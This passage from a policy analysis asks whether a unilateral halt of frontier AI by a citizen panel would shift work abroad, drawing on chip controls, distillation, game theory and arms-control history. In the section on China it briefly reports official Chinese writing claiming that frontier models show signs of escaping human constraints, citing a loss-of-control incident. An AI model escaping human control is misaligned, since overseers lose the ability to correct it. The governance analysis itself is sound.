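Moonshot, one of China's best developers, may depend heavily on these routes. People familiar with the company told Reuters that its usual six months between major releases could grow to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimates suggest, a company would have to lose three quarters of its compute for its research speed to halve. Moonshot may therefore have had most of its research compute abroad four years after the controls began. This is a rough inference from anonymous sources, who may have wanted to show Washington that its rules were working or to persuade Beijing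 to help.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the success of companies such as DeepSeek shows how hard it is for America to slow China with chip controls. But their success doesn't show how well they would have done with unlimited chips. The controls seem to have made Chinese work slower and more expensive without stopping it. A veto on frontier AI would probably be harder to enforce abroad than a limit on chips, because a model is a file, while chips come from a few factories and fill large buildings.

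When one group of customers loses access to foreign chips, others can use them. The Business Times reported that after the November rule, data centres in Asia began approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19. After a veto at home, American developers could rent those same chips to continue their work.

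### What rivals can learn or copy

Most accusations of distillation come from American companies and officials who want tougher measures against China. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited unauthorised distillation when it asked for tighter export controls. In July, Bessent said that officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection. These officials may have good evidence of copying, but their accusations don't show how much it helped the Chinese developers.

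Independent estimates of how much distillation helps are rough. Epoch AI looked at cases where developers had published their methods. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was one of several techniques its developers used. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. R1 scored 72% on a science test, while a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer use several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it.

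Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, doesn't take much data. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But Fedasiuk points out that DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1 came mainly from a change in its own reinforcement learning. He expects that ending large-scale copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

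Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Once rivals know that something works, they know where to spend their effort, and they keep that knowledge even if a panel then vetoes the work.

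Open weights increase the number of developers who could take up the stopped work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese developers publish their weights, and that people had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. If an American panel stopped work, a developer in France or the Gulf could start from the best Chinese model instead of from nothing, though it would still need chips to develop that model further.

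Researchers who move abroad could take their knowledge with them. So far, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions have stayed there, probably in part because of money. According to Epoch, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to America has collapsed, but this doesn't show that researchers already there are leaving. After a veto, the high salaries that kept people in California would no longer be available for frontier work, so their past willingness to stay is a poor guide to what they would do.

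### If a British panel stopped Google DeepMind

Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. It already has AI researchers in California, and most of its data centres are outside Britain. Much of the work a British panel could stop is therefore done by people in London using computers in other countries. If the law covered only training that took place in Britain, those people might be able to continue their work from London.

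A stricter law could forbid anyone in Britain to work on the models. Google could then give the work to its teams in California, who could probably take over some projects within days or weeks, because the code and weights would already be on the company's servers. Moving staff from Britain would take months. An American L-1 visa lets companies bring over managers and specialists who have worked for them abroad for at least a year, but some staff would refuse to move their families.

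Existing British law does little to prevent this. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block some transfers of technology, and in 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But the Act applies when someone gains control of a technology, and Google already controls DeepMind's. A statute that created the veto could explicitly ban such transfers, but the ban would be hard to enforce against engineers in California who already had the files.

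Most of the leakage would therefore come from Google relocating the work. Suppose London did 100 units of work, and Google's other offices absorbed 60 of them, another 25 moved with their staff, and American competitors picked up 5. The leakage rate would be 90%. Since Google would still be doing nearly all the work, with the same safety practices, each unit would carry about the same risk as before, and the veto would reduce total risk by about the amount that 10 units of work had carried. Britain would also lose most of its say over how Google did the relocated work.

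### If an American panel stopped the leading developers

American companies would find it harder to relocate, since no other country has enough spare computing power for all of them. They could start by renting data centres in Asia and build more in friendly countries, perhaps over a year or two. Google could move work to London, the reverse of the British case, if the British government allowed it.

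American law could do more than British law to stop companies moving the work abroad. Exporting advanced chips to many countries already requires a licence, so the government could refuse licences for chips meant for new sites there. Congress could also apply the veto to any company with an American parent, wherever it trained its models, just as the export rules apply to Chinese companies operating in Malaysia. A company might move its headquarters to avoid the veto, but its chips, customers and investors would still be mostly American.

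Controlling the models themselves would be harder. A January 2025 rule required authorisation to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It made exceptions for some companies, and it was part of the broader rule that the Trump administration decided not to enforce. A compute threshold can also miss important models. Epoch speculatively estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, the most capable model at the time, with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would put it below the limit.

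Replacement would probably be the main effect in this case, because Chinese developers would only have to continue their existing work. scaling01's estimates suggest that, at their past pace, they would reach the stopped frontier about nine to 11 months after the last American release, and anything they built after that would be the most advanced AI in the world.

| | British panel stops Google DeepMind | American panel stops leading developers |
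|---|---|---|
| Main kind of leakage | Relocation to California | Replacement by Chinese developers |
| Speed | Days or weeks for projects, months for staff | Roughly nine to 11 months at past speed |
| Main obstacle | Staff who won't move | Shortage of chips |
| Laws that could limit it | Few, unless the veto statute bans transfers | Chip export controls, rules on remote access, revived controls on weights |
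| Who does the work afterwards | Mostly the same company | Companies with weaker safety grades |

### What the figures imply for the leakage rate

For Britain, the leakage rate could easily approach 100%. For America, it depends on what is measured. By RAND's figures, China has about 16% as much computing power as America. If both countries use the same proportion of it for frontier work, Chinese developers who doubled that work in response to a veto would replace only 16 of every 100 units of work stopped in America. To reach the break-even rate of 42% implied by the companies' safety grades, they would have to do 3.7 times as much frontier work as before. With today's chip controls, that would be very hard within a year. If the law allowed American companies to relocate, those that did would add to the leakage.

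Leakage from an American veto could therefore be fairly low when measured in compute. But the lead could pass to China even if Chinese activity didn't increase. That would depend on how fast Chinese developers progressed once the Americans stopped, which nobody has measured.

A delay at Z.ai hints at how much losing access to new American models might slow foreign developers. The Business Times reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but was late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Before the new chip rule, Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year. Its previous flagship, GLM-5.2, came out in June, so the wait would have grown from five months to about six, meaning Z.ai was working at about 83% of its planned speed. Z.ai still had some access to American models, and a complete end to new ones might slow it more.

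Epoch guesses that distillation is worth as much as having two to six times the compute. Under the square-root rule, a developer that lost all of that benefit would slow to between 71% and 41% of its former speed. This probably overstates the slowdown in the first months of a halt, when rivals could keep distilling existing American models. Moonshot's expected slowdown is larger but less relevant, because an American halt would not by itself take away the company's overseas chips.

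These hints suggest that Chinese developers would work at between 40% and 80% of their normal speed during a halt. If America started with a lead of four to eight months, it would stay ahead for between five and 20 months. Researchers could narrow the range by comparing Chinese models released before and after American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation. But Washington restricted overseas computing power in the same autumn, so it will be difficult to tell which change slowed Chinese developers.

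## Whether one country's restraint leads others to follow

The estimates of how fast Chinese developers would work during an American halt assume that they would want to keep going, but a halt might change that. Some supporters of acting alone argue that by giving up something valuable, a country shows it is sincere, makes its rivals less afraid of losing, and proves that a government can restrain this industry. If rivals then chose to slow down, leakage would be negative even if they had all the chips and knowledge they needed.

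### How a costly stop can persuade a rival

A costly signal is an action that reveals someone's intentions because a person with different intentions would probably not have taken it. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) uses the idea to explain how rivals who would both like to cooperate can come to trust each other, which is the problem in the stag hunt.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a country sincerely wants to pace frontier AI. A sincere country would certainly stop its developers, and an insincere one would do so with probability q, perhaps to trick the rival into slowing down. After seeing the stop, the rival's confidence is

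0.4/(0.4 + 0.6q).

If q = 1, the rival learns nothing from the stop and its confidence stays at 40%. If q = 0.25, its confidence rises to 73%. In the stag hunt, pacing made sense above a confidence of two thirds, and the stop raises the rival's confidence to that level only if q is at most one third.

A stop can be a large sacrifice without making q small. With the earlier payoffs, each country gets 2 if both race. If a stop convinces the rival to pace, a sincere country paces too and gets 4, a gain of 2. An insincere country goes back to racing and gets 5, a gain of 3. If stopping reduced either country's payoff by 2.5, only an insincere country would gain from it. A stop is good evidence of sincerity when it reduces an insincere country's payoff by more, say by 4, compared with 1 for a sincere country. That is plausible for a long halt in training, because a country that plans to win the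 race would lose the lead it was counting on.

A stop shorter than the leading country's lead is safe because it gives up little, but a country that meant to keep racing could do the same, so it is a weak signal of restraint. A stop long enough to be convincing could let an unconvinced rival take the lead. And if the rival would rather race alone than have both countries slow down, convincing it that the stop is real would only confirm that it has the chance to race alone.

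### What a citizen panel adds

A government that a panel can overrule has limited its own options, and this can help it negotiate with other countries. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third person $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he will refuse.

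Robert Putnam, a political scientist, extended this to governments in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator plays a "two-level game", bargaining both with foreigners and with people at home. The negotiator's "win-set" is the set of deals that would win approval at home. A small win-set helps the negotiator resist concessions, but if it is too small, no deal satisfies both countries.

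Suppose two countries negotiate a shared cap on the percentage of computing power that companies may spend on research. The rival will accept any cap of at least 15%, and the home government will accept any cap up to 40%, so they could settle anywhere in that range. If a panel forbids anything above 20%, the cap has to fall between 15% and 20%, whereas the government alone might have agreed to a much looser one. If the panel forbids anything above 10%, no deal is possible.

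A panel is also harder to bargain with than a parliament. Governments can win over reluctant legislators with concessions on other matters, but a panel has usually disbanded by the time a foreign government makes a counteroffer. A government that can't restart the work can't threaten to do so, and has nothing left to trade. Hoel identified the same weakness in early commitments on pollution. A partial solution is to borrow from American trade law, under which Congress has at times since 1974 set negotiating goals in advance and then voted on the finished deal without amending it. A panel could do the same if it stayed in existence or could be recalled quickly.

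Rivals would also ask how long the verdict would last. A new panel drawn by lottery might decide differently even if public opinion hadn't changed. If 55% of the public favour a stop, a random panel of 100 has about an 18% chance of lacking a majority for it before anyone deliberates. Requiring a two-thirds majority to lift a stop would cut the chance of an accidental reversal to less than one in 10,000. It would also make the government even less flexible in negotiations, and a legislature could still repeal the whole scheme, much as President Trump in 2018 left the nuclear deal with Iran that his predecessor had concluded three years earlier.

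Because the panel's verdict shows only what informed citizens want, a foreign government might conclude that the country's leaders would still race if they could, perhaps through a secret military project. The leaders' decision to create the panel is better evidence of what they want, because they took a risk by giving citizens chosen by lottery a binding veto before knowing how the panel would vote. Ordinary members also have no AI products to protect, so a rival can't easily dismiss their verdict as a commercial trick.

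### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since 1943. He limited research to defence, ordered the army to destroy its stocks, and extended the decision to toxins the following February. He asked for nothing in return. But his advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that continuing would encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore gave up fairly little to signal restraint.

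Four months before Nixon's announcement, Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but dropped that demand in March 1971. The two superpowers and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Nixon's decision probably helped, since the United States could hardly have promoted a ban on weapons it was still making.

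The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost at once. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that became the core of the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit to the programme until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

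Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent in the 1960s to pass Moscow false information about nerve gas research. Nixon's restraint contributed to a treaty but not to Soviet restraint, and the treaty provided no inspectors who could have shown either side what the other was doing.

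Huge data centres are easier to find than fermenters, so a secret frontier AI programme of that size would be harder to run. The more relevant worry is probably that a rival would slow its visible training runs but continue research on algorithms, which needs less equipment and leaves fewer traces.

### Nuclear tests from 1985 to 1996

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The moratorium was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. President Reagan refused. His administration said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that nobody could verify a ban adequately, and that the United States needed tests to keep its own weapons reliable. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet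 Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratorium had more effect on people outside the White House. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held back, though it dropped the measure before a summit that October. Under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists from an environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that a ban was impossible to verify. The two governments opened formal talks on testing in November 1987. The 18 months of Soviet restraint did not change American behaviour, but they gave the US government's domestic critics a better case.

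The American moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, sometimes presented as an example that others followed, itself followed Soviet and French pauses. Gorbachev had announced another one-year pause in October 1991, which Russia kept, and France had suspended testing in April 1992. Neither pause came purely from goodwill, since Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site in August 1991 and the Cold War was over.

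Congress imposed the American pause in nuclear testing on President Bush, who reluctantly signed it in October 1992 because it was part of a spending bill he wanted for other reasons. The law stopped tests for nine months, allowed a few more until September 1996, and then banned them unless another country tested. It is a useful precedent for limits that a country's own institutions impose on its government, and for limits with an escape clause.

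Other countries responded in very different ways:

- Britain stopped at once, because it tested its weapons at the American site in Nevada.
- Russia continued the pause it had already begun.
- France tested six more weapons in 1995 and 1996, then stopped for good.
- China kept testing until July 1996, shortly before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

Only Britain clearly stopped testing nuclear weapons because America did, and it had no choice. The equivalent in frontier AI would be a country whose developers could work only on American computers. China kept testing while America, Russia and Britain held back, and by 1996 it had the data it wanted. A country that expects a general agreement has a reason to speed up its work before the agreement takes effect.

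### The nuclear cuts of 1991

The quickest response came in autumn 1991. On 27 September, Bush announced that America would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. He also took bombers off alert, cancelled some new missiles and invited Gorbachev to do the same. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts and added the test moratorium. In January 1992 Bush and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, each promised further cuts.

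This looks very much like a proposal by the psychologist Charles Osgood. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that a country should reduce tension by announcing a limited concession, inviting a response, and going further if it gets one. Bush kept most of America's strategic weapons, so he would have lost little if Gorbachev had refused.

But both governments feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the country was breaking apart, and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were scattered across republics that might soon be independent. Gorbachev had good reasons to collect these weapons whatever Bush did. Bush's announcement probably affected the speed and size of the Soviet cuts more than whether they happened. It also let Gorbachev present the cuts at home as a fair exchange. Neither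 side could inspect the other's tactical weapons, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its part.

In these cases, other countries followed mostly when they already wanted to stop or depended on the country that had stopped. America's leaders had also come to see the weapons they gave up in 1969 and 1991 as useless or dangerous to keep. Few leaders think of frontier AI that way. A serious accident might change their minds, as the attempted coup did in 1991.

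### Leading by example in the laboratory

Researchers can use experiments to compare what happens with and without restraint, a comparison that history doesn't provide. Most of these experiments use a public-goods game, in which players divide money between themselves and a shared project. In one well-known version, from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), four players each have 20 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. A token put into the project pays 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group receives 1.6 in total, but the contributor has a net loss of 0.6.

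The researchers asked 44 students how much they would give at each possible average contribution from the rest of their group. Half gave more when others gave more, although most didn't fully match them. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did, and another 14% gave more as others did up to a point, then gave less. An example can therefore influence many people, but a large minority will take advantage of it.

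The game also shows how strong the response must be for the leader to benefit. A leader who gives all 20 tokens gets 8 back and loses 12. The leader recovers those 12 only if the other three players together put in 30 tokens that they would otherwise have kept, which is 10 each, or half of what they have.

In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) had one player, the leader, contribute before the others. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at once. Contributions rose further when the leader could exclude a player from the group for a round. A leader with this power resembles a country that sets an example and also controls access to its market. But most groups that could vote to have a leader ended up without one.

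Risk from AI is closer to a game about a public bad, in which an investment benefits the investor but harms everyone. Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) ran such a game in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, partly to find out whether a country should go first on environmental problems. Followers invested 13% less in the harmful option when a leader set a good example, a statistically significant but small effect. If China does 16 units of frontier work for every 100 in America, and it responded to an American halt by cutting that work by 13%, it would do about 2 fewer units. Leakage would be −2%, which is better than zero but wouldn't stop China from taking the lead.

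An example works better when the leader knows something that the followers don't. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an experiment in which two players each decided whether to put one unit into a project that was equally likely to pay both of them 0, 0.75 or 1.5 per unit. If only the leader knows the value, the follower can infer from the leader's contribution that it isn't 0. The follower then expects an average of 1.125, which is more than the 1 from keeping the unit, and should contribute too. That also makes leading worthwhile at 0.75, because two contributions pay the leader 1.5. Leaders raised contributions in this version, but not when both players knew the value from the start.

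The best argument for restraint by the leading country may be that it would give other countries evidence of danger. American developers see how the most capable models behave before anyone else does, so if they stopped even though they would lose a great deal, Chinese officials might infer that the danger was real. A citizen panel's decision to halt development would provide this evidence only if the panel had seen information from inside the companies and foreigners trusted its account. A British or Brazilian panel with no access to unreleased models would reveal much less.

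Going first can also backfire. *Sequential vs. simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on a game in which one player's contribution makes the other's less valuable, as in Hoel's model of pollution. Players contributed less in total when they moved in turn than when they moved at the same time. AI restraint would resemble this game if a rival thought that an American halt made its own restraint less necessary rather than more useful.

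The players in these games were individuals, mostly students, playing for small sums. They did not risk losing a war or have to answer to a government, and everyone could see exactly what the leader had given. A country's restraint is likely to be less visible and its rivals more suspicious, so their response could well be weaker than 13%.

### How China received American talk of slowing down

Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 were mostly hostile. The experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times saw it as a way to contain China. They had some reason to, because Amodei had asked in the same essay for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. One of them, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Foreign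 Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

People tend to distrust offers from rivals. In a study from the 1980s, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed the plan to Reagan, 90% thought it was fair or favoured America, compared with 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

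China rejected US calls to slow AI development but still acknowledges that AI is dangerous. That same weekend in September, its minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including one to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke suggests that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. But The Straits Times also reported, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that worry American researchers.

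The clearest official statement of that worry appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also writes that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival, and that no country can cope with such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs warns that it may not signal a change of policy.

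The article doesn't propose slowing down. Qing Yuan wants China and other countries to build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and blames unnamed countries' repeated export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) had been more explicit in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a July commentary on the journal's website. It treats the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as proof that loss of control is a real risk and that America pays too little attention to safety. It calls for faster governance alongside continued development, and firmly opposes refusing to develop AI.

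Some people featured in Chinese state media hold views closer to those of the American campaigners. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in February with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the slogan "Better slow than sorry". State media would be unlikely to print this if the subject were forbidden. An American stop might give people like Zeng a stronger argument, as the Soviet testing moratorium did for critics in Congress, but they have far fewer ways to pressure their government.

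Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, doubts that anyone would follow a country that slowed down alone. He told a Chinese news site that as long as one side refuses to be bound, other countries have little incentive to slow down alone (澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026)). He wants America and China to start with a shared system for detecting and responding to AI incidents.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

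Trump and Xi Jinping met twice that autumn, and most of what the public knows about their understandings on AI comes from officials' remarks. After the Washington summit on 25 September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments had agreed to create a channel between them. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), published on a small AI news site, described only a continued dialogue and a plan to discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Trump said he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

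Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence about AI. The other claims about what they agreed on AI come from Americans who spoke the next day.

| Reported outcome | Who reported it | In China's account? |
|---|---|---|
| "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump, in public remarks | No |
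| Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview | No |
| More coordination on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | Xinhua | Yes, as Xi's proposal |
| An action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries | Xinhua | Yes, as an agreement, with no mention of AI |

Bessent says both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

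None of these understandings would slow frontier development. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still train the most capable model it can. Other American actions that month suggested that the United States was still competing. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent told the same interviewer that American companies had to keep their technological lead. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips also remained unresolved.

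### Why talk is a poor guide to an actual stop

Calls to slow down require little sacrifice, so q is close to 1 in the formula for a rival's confidence. The people making the calls also lacked the power to bring about a slowdown. While the heads of AI companies were asking for restraint, Trump dismissed the industry's pleas for regulation as a hoax, according to 华侨网's *业界大佬齐发声后，研究人员再发警告* (2026). Chinese officials who ignored the calls were therefore reacting sensibly to weak evidence, and their reaction doesn't show that they would ignore stronger evidence, such as idle data centres and cancelled training runs.

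The *Qiushi* article and Xi's remarks about human control are not a promise to match an American halt either. While the United States is racing, Chinese officials can agree that AI is dangerous without giving anything up. If it stopped, China could take the lead within about a year by continuing, and the same officials would have to choose between doing that and acting on their stated belief.

China's response to an actual stop would also depend on America's other policies. If a panel halted American training while Washington kept tightening chip controls, Beijing could still see the halt as a plan to hold China back until America resumed. Easing the controls would make the stop look more sincere, but it would also help Chinese developers overtake American ones if they weren't persuaded to stop. A smaller trial would carry less risk. America could hold back one important model for a fixed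 period, let foreign experts confirm that it had done so, and see whether Chinese companies changed their own training plans. America would give up less in the trial than in a halt, so a weak response wouldn't rule out a stronger one later. But a matching delay by Chinese companies would be much better evidence that China would follow than anything either government has said.
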